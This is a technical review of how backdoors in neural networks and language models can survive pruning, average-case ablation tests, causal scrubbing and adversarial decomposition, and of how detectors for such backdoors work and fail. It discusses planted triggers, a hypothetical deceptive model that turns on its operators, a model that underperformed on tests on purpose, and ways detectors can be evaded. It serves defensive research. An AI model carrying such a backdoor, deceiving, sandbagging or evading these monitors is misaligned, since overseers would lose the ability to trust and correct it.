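Min and colleagues explain the difference by how far each treatment moves the weights away from the backdoored network. They tested mixtures of the treated and backdoored networks' weights in varying proportions. For networks treated with the standard defences, the attack success rate passed 20% when the backdoored weights made up somewhat more than half of the mixture. For the network trained on the real trigger, the backdoor stayed inactive until they made up more than 80%.

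A defence based on this finding uses an estimated trigger and pushes the weights further from the backdoored ones. After the same extra training, the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 stayed below 5% with this defence, and clean accuracy was about two points lower than before treatment.

A backdoor that needs retraining to work is less dangerous than one that already works, but people often fine-tune models after pruning, so a low attack success rate measured before fine-tuning may not last. In the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, a suppressed backdoor returned even after training that did not include the trigger.

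### When two parts cancel

One part of a network can also produce a harmful response that never appears because another part counteracts it. Suppose that, on a rare kind of input, part A raises the score of a wrong answer by 8 and part B lowers it by 8. Neither part does anything on other inputs.

| Parts left in the network | Effect on the wrong answer's score |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0 |
| A only | +8 |
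| B only | −8 |
| neither | 0 |

The intact network behaves normally even on the rare input, so a tester who tried that input would find nothing wrong. Deleting B makes the harmful response appear on that input. B has no effect on ordinary inputs, so an average-case test would classify it as safe to delete.

Deleting A and B together changes nothing on any input, so a test that ablates a whole residue at once can find no effect even though deleting half of it would be harmful. The test's result applies only to the exact set of parts it removed.

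Training could create such a pair by accident, if it suppresses an unwanted response by adding an opposing one instead of erasing the original.

In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2026) deliberately built language models whose harmful behaviour appears only after pruning. A safety test on a full model therefore doesn't show that a pruned copy is safe, and anyone who plans to deploy the copy has to test it separately.

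### How much must the weights change to flip an answer?

If deleting a residue changes the weights by a small enough amount, it can't change the network's answer to a given input. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, calculate how small is small enough. Their limit depends on the margin, which is the right answer's lead over the runner-up in score, and on L, the most that the scores can move per unit of change in the weights. Both are specific to the input. The answer can flip only if

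size of weight change ≥ margin / (√2 × L)

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to individual weights. The √2 appears because a change can lower one score and raise the other at the same time.

Evans and Tanner applied this to one image and a ResNet-18 with a backdoor of the kind that pruning exposes. The margin was 2.55 and L was about 564, so no change to the weights smaller than about 0.0032 could flip the answer. Pruning 10% of the weights changed them by 0.0020, which is within the limit. From 11%, the limit no longer ruled out a flip, but the answer did not flip until 17%, when the change was 0.0914, about 29 times the limit.

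The limit is so cautious because it assumes that every change pushes in the most damaging direction, which is rarely true of pruning. Its reliability also depends on L, which Evans and Tanner estimated from how the scores respond to very small changes in the weights. A strict guarantee needs a value of L that also holds for larger changes.

They also derive the exact minimum change to a single layer that can flip an answer, under certain conditions. They checked it on a five-layer network by training one layer at a time to flip an answer with as little change as possible. Every successful change was at least as large as the calculated minimum, and in the fourth layer the smallest was within 6% of it.

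In the last layer, L is the norm of the signal that the layer receives, so a small deletion can have a large effect on a rare input. When the trigger is present, the last 1,000 neurons of the toy block each output 5, so the signal's norm is about 158. Deleting their 1,000 outgoing weights of 0.01 changes the weights by only 0.32 in norm, but it moves the wrong answer's score by 50. On clean inputs the signal is zero, so the same deletion has no effect.

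Evans and Tanner found a similar rule for another kind of compression, which splits the last layer's weight matrix into components and discards the weakest. Each discarded component reduces the margin by

strength × preference × match

Removing a component reduces the margin by the product of its strength, preference and match. Strength is the component's size (its singular value), preference is how much it favours the right answer over the runner-up, and match is how strongly the input activates it. The answer flips if the total reduction from all discarded components exceeds the margin. Removing a component with a strength of 0.1 and a preference of 1 reduces the margin by 0.1 when the match is 1, but by 3 when the match is 30. A reduction of 3 would flip the answer for an image with a margin of 2.55. If only a rare input produces such a strong match, tests on ordinary inputs won't reveal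 the problem.

These guarantees cover one input at a time. Someone who prunes a network can calculate the limit for every image in a test set, but not for a triggered image they don't have. A single limit for all possible images wouldn't work either. Any classifier has images on the border between two answers, where the margin is zero, so even a tiny deletion could change an answer if it affects the scores there.

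## How much does a small average effect prove?

A small average effect limits how often a large effect can occur, but only loosely, and only for the kind of input used in the test.

### From an average to a frequency

Suppose that ablating a residue raises the loss by some amount on each input, never lowers it, and raises it by ε on average. Let q be the share of inputs on which the rise is at least t. Those inputs alone add at least q × t to the average, and the others can't subtract anything, so q × t is at most ε:

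share of inputs with an effect of at least t ≤ ε / t

Markov's inequality allows an effect that averages 0.001 nats to reach 10 nats on up to one input in 10,000. A service could produce 100 such failures in a day if it handles a million requests.

The average alone can't give a tighter limit, because some residues, such as the toy block, reach that limit exactly. The toy block has an effect of 10 nats on one input in 1,048,576 and none on the rest. To rule out a 10-nat effect on more than one input in a billion, the average would have to be below 0.00000001 nats.

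Markov's inequality also applies to the loss, since −log p is never negative. The OpenAI team accepted circuits with an average task loss of 0.15. Such a circuit could give the right answer a probability of 50% or less on up to 22% of prompts, or have a loss of 10 nats on up to 1.5% of them.

### From a sample to a frequency

In practice, researchers estimate the average from a sample, which may not contain the rare input at all. If an event has probability p on each input, the chance that n independent inputs all miss it is

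(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

This chance falls to 5% when np = ln 20, which is about 3. So if an event never occurs in n inputs, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the event never occurs in 10,000 inputs, its rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. Lowering that limit to one in a billion takes about three billion inputs, again with no occurrences.

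Sampling also weakens the argument from Markov's inequality, because the inequality applies to the true average and a sample only estimates it. If a residue has an effect of 10 nats on one input in 10,000 and none on the rest, a random sample of 10,000 inputs has a 37% chance of missing every affected input, which would make the measured average exactly zero.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate such rates from fewer samples. They studied how often a given token would get the highest score on random inputs to transformers with one, two and four layers. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true rates, picked tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. With that few runs, plain sampling nearly always gives an estimate of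 zero.

Besides plain sampling, there are two ways to estimate how often a model produces a rare output. Importance sampling draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the rare output is more common, then corrects the estimate for that change. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal signals and estimates the rate from its tail. Both beat plain sampling in tests, and importance sampling did best.

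However, importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest tokens it often finds none and estimates the probability as zero, while the best extrapolation method tends to overestimate. Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps, just as a one-in-a-million event is about as likely as 20 heads in a row. It was often less biased, but it samples from a fitted approximation of the model's internal signals, which may be wrong in the tail. All of this work was limited to models with at most four layers and to single-token outputs.

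### Triggers that never occur in the test data

Both limits hold only for the distribution that supplied the inputs. Suppose a trigger is a string of five arbitrary tokens that never occurs in ordinary text. The backdoor's average effect on ordinary text is then exactly zero, and so is the limit from Markov's inequality. Both figures are correct for ordinary text, but anyone who knows the string can still type it and activate the backdoor.

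Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give every possible input some probability. The trigger could then appear, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a given five-token string appears at a given position in uniformly random text only about once in 3 × 10²³ inputs. By the rule of three, ruling out such a trigger would take about 10²⁴ samples. An estimation method would therefore have to work at rates far below any that researchers have tested. Wu and Hilton note that the definition of catastrophe would also have to be very demanding, so that the model couldn't meet it by accident on random text.

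Forecasts of rare behaviour usually assume that future inputs will resemble past ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from small evaluations to much larger deployments, in the hope that past queries are representative for many kinds of risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the risk of a harmful answer for each query in a sample, then calculates the chance that at least one of n new queries will exceed a chosen level of risk:

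1 − (share of queries at or below that level)ⁿ

If 99.99% of queries are at or below a given level, 10,000 new queries have a 63% chance of including one above it. This helps predict what happens as ordinary use grows. But in the experiment, the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same pool of 309 questions, each paraphrased 25 ways. Such a pool would not contain a secret trigger, so the forecast would not cover it.

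### Effects that cancel out

Markov's inequality fails if ablation lowers the loss on some inputs. Suppose an ablation raises the loss by 10 nats on one input in 10,000 and lowers it by 0.001 nats on the rest. The average change is 0.0000001 nats. Applying the inequality to that average would limit 10-nat increases to at most one input in 100 million, which is 10,000 times below the true rate.

Averaging the absolute changes solves this problem. The average becomes 0.002 nats, which is consistent with a 10-nat effect on as many as one input in 5,000, and the true rate is within that limit. Another solution is to measure the difference between the model's full output probabilities before and after the ablation with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative.

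In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson measured both kinds of effect. A weight's "effectiveness" estimates that divergence, and its "helpfulness" is the signed average change in loss when they ablate it. A single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, which makes even the sign of its average hard to establish, so they averaged helpfulness over about a billion tokens.

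### Mean ablation and causal scrubbing

Mean ablation can hide the contribution that one part of a network makes, even to ordinary behaviour. A network trained with parts randomly switched off might learn to use a backup whenever one particular part outputs zero. If that part's average output is zero, mean ablation will activate the backup, and the part will look useless.

To avoid such problems, *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2022) replaces a part's activation with its activation on another input. The researcher first writes down a hypothesis about what each important part computes. Suppose the hypothesis is that one part checks whether the input's first number is greater than 3. The part should then treat 5 and 8 alike, so its activation on an input that starts with 5 can replace its activation on one that starts with 8. Parts that are unimportant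 under the hypothesis get activations from random inputs. The algorithm makes all these swaps together, working back from the output, and then measures the expected loss.

The score is 100% if the loss matches the original model's, and 0% if the loss is as high as when the answers are randomly shuffled. For a small network that checks whether brackets balance, the score fell from 88% to 72% as the hypothesis became more specific. A simple account of how another model continues repeated sequences scored 35%, and a revised version scored 86%. The method can therefore detect when an explanation misses a good deal of common behaviour.

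Causal scrubbing does much worse on a rare trigger. Suppose we test the hypothesis that the toy block is unimportant. On a triggered input, the replacement activation almost certainly comes from a clean input, so the backdoor doesn't fire. But about one clean input in a million receives an activation from a triggered input, and the backdoor fires there. The scrubbed network therefore misfires as often as the original, but on different inputs. If each misfire adds 10 nats of loss, whatever the input, the expected loss doesn't change and the false hypothesis scores 100%.

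The Redwood team compared expected losses rather than the outputs on each input because some of a network's behaviour is noise, and matching every output would mean explaining the noise too. Under that requirement, even a network with random weights, which does nothing interesting, would need a detailed explanation.

That is sensible when the aim is to explain why a model performs well. But a reader pointed out that very different functions can have the same average loss. If the right answer is always zero, a network that computes sin(x) and one that computes cos(x) have the same average squared error over a full cycle, although they disagree almost everywhere. Comparing the networks' outputs on each input would reveal the difference. The same kind of comparison would reveal the toy backdoor only if the test data included the trigger.

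The Redwood team acknowledge that their tests can use only the data supplied, and that a wrong hypothesis can pass if it leaves out a part of the network that hurts performance on that data. For example, a network may have one circuit that applies a rule of thumb and another that suppresses the first where the rule fails. On inputs where the rule works, the second circuit only hurts performance, so a hypothesis that ignores it can score better than it should. One of the researchers later admitted being unsure what the percentages mean, and whether explanations with such scores are mostly right or basically useless.

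### A decision that never varies

A part of a network can be decisive for safety and still have no measurable effect on any training input. An example comes from the debate on mechanistic anomaly detection, a proposed way to detect when a model produces an output for an unusual reason. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano (2022) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests finding an explanation of the model's behaviour on trusted data, then flagging any new input for which that explanation does not account for the output.

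In the comments, Vikrant Varma raised a possible counterexample. On every training input, a deceptive model might reason about whether to deceive. That reasoning would be part of the normal explanation, so a later betrayal might not look unusual.

Christiano replied with a hypothetical model that repeatedly decides whether to tell the truth or turn against its operators. During training it always decides to tell the truth, so replacing the decision with its training average changes nothing, and an explanation with the decision fixed at that average still covers all the training behaviour. If the model later decides to lie, that explanation can't account for the lie, and the detector flags it.

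The same substitution would mislead an average-case test. Neither mean ablation nor causal scrubbing would show an effect from the part that makes the decision, because every replacement activation would contain the same decision. Absolute changes would also be zero. The part would end up in the residue, and more training data of the same kind would not change that.

If researchers permanently freeze the output of the part that decides whether to lie at its training average, the model will keep telling the truth, provided no other part can make that decision. If they only ignore the part, the model can still decide to lie. Christiano's detector takes a third option. It lets the part run but checks whether the explanation still works without it.

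A detector of this kind doesn't have to guess the trigger, because it examines each input as it arrives. But it needs a workable definition of an explanation, which ARC did not have when it published the proposal. A former ARC researcher has argued that a scheming model may always act for the same reason, to gain power in the long run. The detector could then miss a betrayal because it would have the same explanation as the model's normal behaviour, and harmless but unfamiliar events might set off false alarms.

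Experiments so far rely on simpler signals. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that detectors worked on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks tested. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses backdoors as its main test and measures how well a set of trusted examples can explain the model's behaviour on a new input.

### Is the residue just noise?

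*Lurking in the Noise*, a forum post, argues that training shapes every part of a network and so will make use of whatever an interpretation leaves out. It gives the analogy of a biologist whose model of a dangerous bacterium explains 90% of the variation in how much protein the bacterium makes. The biologist treats the other 10% as noise, finds no protein that responds to heat, and sterilises everything at 40 °C. The bacterium survives because it senses heat through the folding of its RNA, which was part of the 10%.

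A reader objected that such bacteria evolve to spread rather than to kill, and the author conceded the point. A similar correction applies to neural networks, because training reinforces whatever lowers the training loss and so does not directly reinforce a harmful response whose trigger never appears in the data.

The opposing view is that most residue is noise. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. *A tale of three theories*, a forum post from January 2026, argues that this interference causes unavoidable fluctuations in how the loss responds to the weights, even with unlimited, highly structured training data.

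Turner and colleagues tested what such interference does in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model as about 331 million "virtual weights", each a direct connection between two readable elements, such as an input token and an output token. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" makes the model more likely to predict "utions" next. "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so on that data the connection can only make predictions worse, but other paths usually outweigh it.

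Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. Many of the weights were useful, even though this small increase seems to support the noise view. In a random sample of 7,765, about 48% lowered the loss on average and 13% did nothing. The remaining 40% or so raised it, although many of these averages were too close to zero to be sure of the sign. The total benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm of the others.

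These results fit neither view completely. After training, a large share of the weights were of some use, but many others did slight harm, so training had not optimised every part. The average rise of 0.01 nats also doesn't show that removing the 70% was harmless on every token. The loss could have risen by 10 nats on one token in 1,000 and stayed the same on the rest. If it fell on some tokens, the rises on others could have been larger or more common.

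*Signal in the Noise*, by Gong, Lai and colleagues, found evidence that interference between features is not random. Similar patterns appeared in models with different architectures and training, and they affected the models' behaviour. This doesn't show that training produced the patterns because they serve a purpose. They may reflect associations in the text that all the models learned from.

The argument in *Lurking in the Noise* is most convincing when something rewards the hidden behaviour. Poisoned training data can do this, and so can training that rewards a bad behaviour while penalising any sign of it in the readable part of the network. The post warns that this second kind of training pushes the behaviour into the rest of the network. Turner and colleagues' model was trained in neither way, so its mostly weak residue is little evidence of what a network trained in either way would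 contain.

Accidental interference could also matter on unusual inputs. The connection from "IN" to "utions" does little damage on ordinary text because other paths usually outweigh it. On text unlike the training data, those paths might be weaker, and the connection could determine the output.

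## Can a search for the worst case do better?

A worst-case search can find flaws that an average hides, but only among the cases it searches. It looks for the input or ablation on which a residue matters most. The most developed example, adversarial parameter decomposition, searches over ablations but runs them on ordinary text, so like an average-case test, it can miss a trigger that the text doesn't contain. Other methods look for the trigger itself or compare the suspect model with a clean one, but each needs something a defender may not have.

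### Splitting a network into rank-one parts

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, break each weight matrix of a language model into subcomponents. Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, whose output lies along one fixed direction and is scaled by how strongly the input points in another. If a matrix connects 768 inputs to 3,072 neurons, describing a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers, while describing the full matrix takes about 2.4 million. A matrix may have more subcomponents than rows or columns, because networks can represent more features than they have dimensions.

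The subcomponents don't add up exactly to the original matrix, so the method keeps track of what is left over:

Δ = original matrix − sum of its subcomponents

Training keeps Δ small, but Δ can have any rank, so it could contain more complicated computations than a subcomponent can.

A second network predicts each subcomponent's causal importance at each token. An importance of 1 means the model needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means that ablating it, partly or completely, should make no difference. A penalty pushes the importances towards zero so that as few subcomponents as possible count as needed. Δ has an importance of zero on every input by definition, whatever it does.

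To test the predictions, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

mask = importance + (1 − importance) × r

Here r can be any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always keeps its full strength, one with importance 0.3 can shrink to 30%, and one with importance 0 can disappear, as can Δ. Some values of r are random, and an optimiser chooses others to do the most damage, repeatedly nudging them in the direction that increases the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original's. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and the importances to keep the masked model's predictions as close as possible to the original's under both kinds of mask.

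This is much stricter than switching off a whole residue at once. For example, the optimiser can remove just one of the two cancelling parts described earlier, so the method has to mark both as important on that input.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, showed that an earlier version, which used only random masks, could recover the known mechanisms of several toy models. Random masks alone weren't enough for language models. After such training, an optimiser could still find ablations of supposedly unimportant parts that made the predictions worse than chance.

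### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the adversarial version on a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on about 52 billion tokens of varied text. They split 24 of its weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these count as alive (mean importance above 10⁻⁶). On average, the model needs about 205 subcomponents per token.

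They then measured the loss with different parts switched on. The table's last column shows how far through its own training the original model was when it had the same loss.

| What runs | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Subcomponents with random masks, without Δ | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above zero | 2.94 | 11.8% |

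Dropping Δ raises the loss by only 0.01 nats, but the model needed the last 17.6% of its training, about 9 billion tokens, to lower the loss by that much. Δ doesn't necessarily contain what the model learned in that period, but a residue with this much effect is not obviously noise.

The results of the adversarial search depend heavily on how long it runs:

| Search steps | Divergence from the original model (nats) |
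|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would diverge from the original by at most 10.8 nats. After 320 steps, the masked model is therefore far worse than one that guesses at random, even though the search weakened only parts that the method had classified as unimportant.

### A component used once in ten million tokens

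Suppose a subcomponent has an importance of 1 on one token in ten million and zero on all others. Its mean importance is

1 / 10,000,000 = 10⁻⁷

This is a tenth of the cut-off, so the subcomponent would count as dead, along with about 29,000 others. The toy block from earlier would have a mean importance of about 0.00000095, just below the cut-off.

A pattern that occurs once in ten million tokens is still common enough for a model to learn. It would have appeared about 5,200 times in the original model's training text, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to create a backdoor. The decomposition was trained on about 13 billion tokens, in which the pattern would have appeared about 1,300 times.

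Researchers use the cut-off to choose which subcomponents to count, without deleting the rest. There are good reasons to have one. Bushnaq and colleagues report that mean importances usually show a sharp gap between alive and dead subcomponents, and that many very small importances are meaningless. But a researcher who reads only the live subcomponents would ignore this one even though it would still run.

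### Can a test be too strict?

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that surviving every possible ablation may be too strict a requirement. Suppose a network has 10,000 circuits that are not in use on some input, but each still shifts an answer's score up or down by 0.01. If the signs are random, the shifts mostly cancel and typically add up to about 1. An optimiser that removes all the negative ones leaves a total of about 50. Random masks would almost never produce this combination, and nobody editing the model would choose it by accident. The team would like to call such circuits unimportant, since the model isn't really using them.

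To stop the search from exploiting this kind of noise, they make it use the same values of r for every text in an evaluation batch. They also suggest judging robustness by the ablations that researchers would realistically perform, on the inputs they care about. They admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

Their argument is convincing for someone who wants to edit a model, for example to remove its knowledge of biology. It is less convincing as an excuse for the divergence of 40.2, because a shared choice of r caused that divergence on average across 128 texts. The team expect much more robustness to be achievable.

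Sharing r across a batch makes the search less useful for finding backdoors. Those 128 texts contain 65,536 tokens, so an ablation that adds 40 nats of divergence on a single token raises the average by only 0.0006 nats, which gives the optimiser almost no signal towards it.

A more basic limitation is that the search varies the ablations but not the inputs, which come from ordinary text. If the toy trigger is missing from the batch, every neuron in the toy block outputs zero. Scaling down the block's weights can't change that, so the divergence is exactly zero however many steps the search takes. All the weights within each layer of the block are equal, so each layer is a rank-one matrix and five subcomponents could describe the entire backdoor. The method would correctly mark all five as unimportant on every clean input.

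### Searching for inputs or comparing models

Five other kinds of test vary the input or use a second model for comparison. They differ most in what a defender must already have.

| Method | What it examines | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial circuit evaluation | inputs built from a task template | a proposed circuit and the template |
| Rare-output estimation | inputs from a specified distribution | the distribution and the unwanted output |
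| Trigger recovery | candidate triggers | usually the backdoor's behaviour |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | internal signals of a suspect model and a clean one | a clean model and prompts related to the trigger |
| Weight-difference analysis | weights before and after fine-tuning | the original weights and inputs that contain the trigger |

### The worst inputs for a known circuit

A researcher can look at the inputs where a circuit matches its model worst, as well as how well it matches on average. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tests three published circuits this way. Two are in GPT-2 small, where one names the person who receives a gift in a short story and the other completes a range of years with a later year. The third is in a four-layer model and names the next parameter in the description of a Python function.

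For each task, they paired 1,000 inputs with 1,000 others. They ran the model on one input of each pair while everything outside the circuit received its values from the other. This gave a million measurements of how far the circuit's predictions diverged from the full model's, in nats:

| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
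| Python parameter | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |

The averages are already high, partly because uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso mixed the inputs more freely than the original tests of these circuits did. The worst cases are more useful as a clue to what the circuits are missing. In the gift task, they often involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers think it plausible that parts of the model outside the circuit are dormant in most contexts and become active in romantic ones, which would be a triggered response that nobody planted.

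A high divergence doesn't always mean the circuit has failed, though. In the ten worst cases for the years task, the circuit and the model still agreed on the most likely answer. The divergence probably came from pairing a late year, which leaves few valid answers, with an early year, which leaves many.

The test doesn't classify models as safe or unsafe, so it has no hit rate or false-alarm rate. With about 31,000 independent samples, it can bound how bad all but the worst 0.1% of cases are, but only for inputs that fit the template. The gift template had only eight possible objects, so a trigger outside that list would never come up.

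### Estimating how often an output occurs

Wu and Hilton tested two approaches to estimating how likely a rare output is. Importance sampling has to find an input that produces the output, while activation extrapolation does not.

Importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the rare behaviour, and it uses gradients to identify changes to the input that would raise the output's score. One version treats each position in the text separately. The other can find combinations of tokens that work only together, and it did better on the larger models.

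Their best extrapolation method can estimate the probability of the unwanted output without finding an input that triggers it. The method splits each recorded internal signal into two uncorrelated parts, then recombines parts from different inputs. From 65,536 runs of the model, this produces about 4.3 billion artificial signals. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the unwanted output. Parulekar and Liu point out that the estimate can be biased because the method treats the two parts as independent, and they may be uncorrelated without being independent.

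Although extrapolation was less accurate in their tests, Wu and Hilton are still interested in it because searching for inputs can be impractical. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a scrambled code. Nobody can practically find an input that produces a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate because the hashes behave like random numbers.

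A backdoor is a harder case than this example because the model has deliberately been made to behave differently on the trigger than on other inputs. If none of the recorded inputs activated the backdoor, recombining their signals gives no information about what the model would do when the backdoor is activated.

Both approaches estimate a probability instead of raising an alarm, so the relevant error is the gap between the estimate and the true probability. The experiments drew each input token independently and looked for a single output token. Wu and Hilton consider the single-token target unrealistic, because a developer could filter out a dangerous token. The behaviour people worry about usually takes many tokens or actions.

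### Recovering the trigger

Neural Cleanse is the standard way to recover a trigger from an image classifier. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign every image to that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, the patch is probably a trigger. The defender doesn't need to know which class the attacker chose, but the method relies on one small pattern working on all images.

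*Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) tested Neural Cleanse and four other defences on BadNets backdoors in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and road signs. The overall detection rate fell from 20% at full precision to 0% when the weights were stored as 8-bit numbers, a common step before deployment. The backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time after this change. The experiment was small and did not measure false alarms, but it suggests that defenders should test the compressed network they plan to use as well as the original.

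In language models, searches for triggers usually start from a known bad behaviour. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, andrq, Hua and colleagues (2025) looked for triggers that are concepts rather than fixed strings. They trained three backdoors into Llama 3.1 8B. The first made the model reply "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to any prompt about fruit. The second activated only on prompts that combined fruit and snow sports, and the third only on prompts that combined astrology and prophetic language.

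In their simplest method, they took ordinary prompts and calculated which changes to the model's internal state would make the known reply more likely. They then compared those changes with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal states into directions that people can often label. For the fruit backdoor, the top two features concerned fruit and harvests. Their methods recovered all three triggers, including one in a blind test where the searcher knew only the reply.

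The same methods failed in more realistic settings. The team trained a model on false reports that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to trace its warnings about bananas back to peanuts. They found changes that produced the warnings, but none were recognisably related to peanuts. andrq and colleagues call the successes weak evidence, partly because the replies in the toy backdoors were related to their triggers.

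Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe a larger test in a forum post. They trained a few hundred backdoored versions of six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and assumed that the defender knew the attacker's aim, such as stopping the model from refusing harmful requests. They compared three ways to find the trigger:

- A standard gradient search for prompts that produce the behaviour recovered the planted trigger in 0% of cases. It found general ways around the model's refusals instead.
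- A version that also tried to change the model's internal signal for refusal broke through more often, but again never found the trigger.
- A scan of the vocabulary recovered the trigger in 42% of cases. It used second derivatives to measure how sharply each token changed the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals.

Many other tokens also set off the behaviour, and in one model the planted trigger ranked only in the middle. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that replacement words could produce harmful responses in backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. A defender may therefore detect a backdoor without identifying its original trigger. But a string that gets past refusals is weak evidence of a backdoor unless it fails on a clean model. Zhu and colleagues made this kind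 of comparison for image classifiers.

A scan also becomes impractical for longer triggers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 single-token triggers but 2.5 billion possible pairs.

### Comparing the suspect's signals with a clean model's

Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender has to know the attacker's aim, because a search for any triggered behaviour would raise too many false alarms. Every model has countless harmless triggers, such as an instruction to reply in Spanish. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to detect hidden behaviour without knowing the attacker's aim.

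The method compares the suspect model with a public model assumed to be clean. It first fine-tunes the clean model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal signals match the suspect's. The clean model learns the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden behaviour, because these prompts never trigger it. The method then runs both models on new prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the models' signals differ.

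The new prompts come in 518 groups of ten, each on one theme. For a model with a backdoor triggered by people obsessed with Harry Potter, the difference for a group that only mentioned the books was about six standard deviations above the average for all groups. None of the prompts in that group would have activated the backdoor. An auditor who didn't know the trigger could start investigating from this group.

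Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, eight of them backdoored. When they ran held-out prompts containing the triggers, the signals in all eight backdoored models differed by at least seven standard deviations. A more realistic test checked whether related groups ranked highly when the trigger was missing. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the eight models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with about 0.2 to 0.3 for a random order. The method also gave strong signals for a model that deliberately underperformed on tests, but one of two models suspected of political censorship had no relevant group in its top ten.

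These results don't give a false-alarm rate. The team treats the top 5% of groups as unusual, so about 26 groups are flagged in any model, including a clean one, and someone still has to decide which of them matter. The team also wrote a few groups to be close to the triggers, so a general collection of prompts might give weaker results.

The method works best when the trigger is a topic. If the trigger is an arbitrary password, no ordinary prompt is related to it, and the signals may differ only when the password appears. It is also hard to guarantee that a model is clean, and even two clean models can differ in how they refuse sensitive requests. The team warns that finding nothing suspicious does not prove that there is no hidden behaviour.

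Letting the suspect model generate text without a prompt may bring a search closer to an unknown trigger, because the model may have memorised some of the poisoned examples. An appendix to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 such texts was related to the Harry Potter backdoor. Ranking the texts by comparing the two models' signals put it second, between two meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic.

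### Comparing weights before and after fine-tuning

A defender who has the model from before fine-tuning can subtract its weights from the fine-tuned model's weights to isolate everything that fine-tuning changed. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses this difference to monitor a running model for triggers.

For each of two weight matrices in every layer, they find the 20 directions in which the change is strongest, which gives 1,280 directions in a model with 32 layers. They record how closely the model's internal signals line up with each direction on ordinary conversations, and keep the highest and lowest values as that direction's range. Any later input that falls outside one of these ranges raises an alarm and extends the range.

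False alarms become rarer as the system processes more inputs. If all inputs are ordinary, the chance that the nth one sets a new high or low for a given direction is 2/n. With 1,280 directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most 2,560/n, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% takes about 256,000 inputs. The rate can be lower in practice because one unusual input often sets records in several directions.

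The team tested nine combinations of training method and trigger. All the backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests.

| Training method | Triggered responses flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, five triggers | 67–100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Full fine-tuning, three triggers | 56–99% | about 1% |
| Poisoned human feedback, one type of trigger | 99.8% | 0.7% |

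The 67% result was for triggers that included "2024" and "OpenAI", which probably also appeared in the ordinary conversations. If the calibration data contain the trigger, its signal becomes part of the normal range.

These are the best detection rates of the five methods, but even a 1% false-alarm rate would give a service with a million requests a day about 10,000 false alarms. If one request contained the trigger, someone would have to find it among the false alarms.

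Zhong and Raghunathan note that the method also can't find a backdoor in advance if nobody uses the trigger during calibration, and that an attacker who knows about the method could evade it. When they analysed the weights directly, without the original model, detection ranged from perfect to little better than chance.

### Would any of these methods find the toy backdoor?

A gradient search would do no better. With 19 of the 20 bits on, the toy neuron is still just below its threshold, so changing a bit slightly has no effect on its output. The gradient is zero, as it is when no bits are on, so it doesn't show that the input is close to the trigger. Trying all 1,048,576 inputs would find the trigger, but if the neuron had 200 input bits, there would be about 10⁶⁰ inputs to try.

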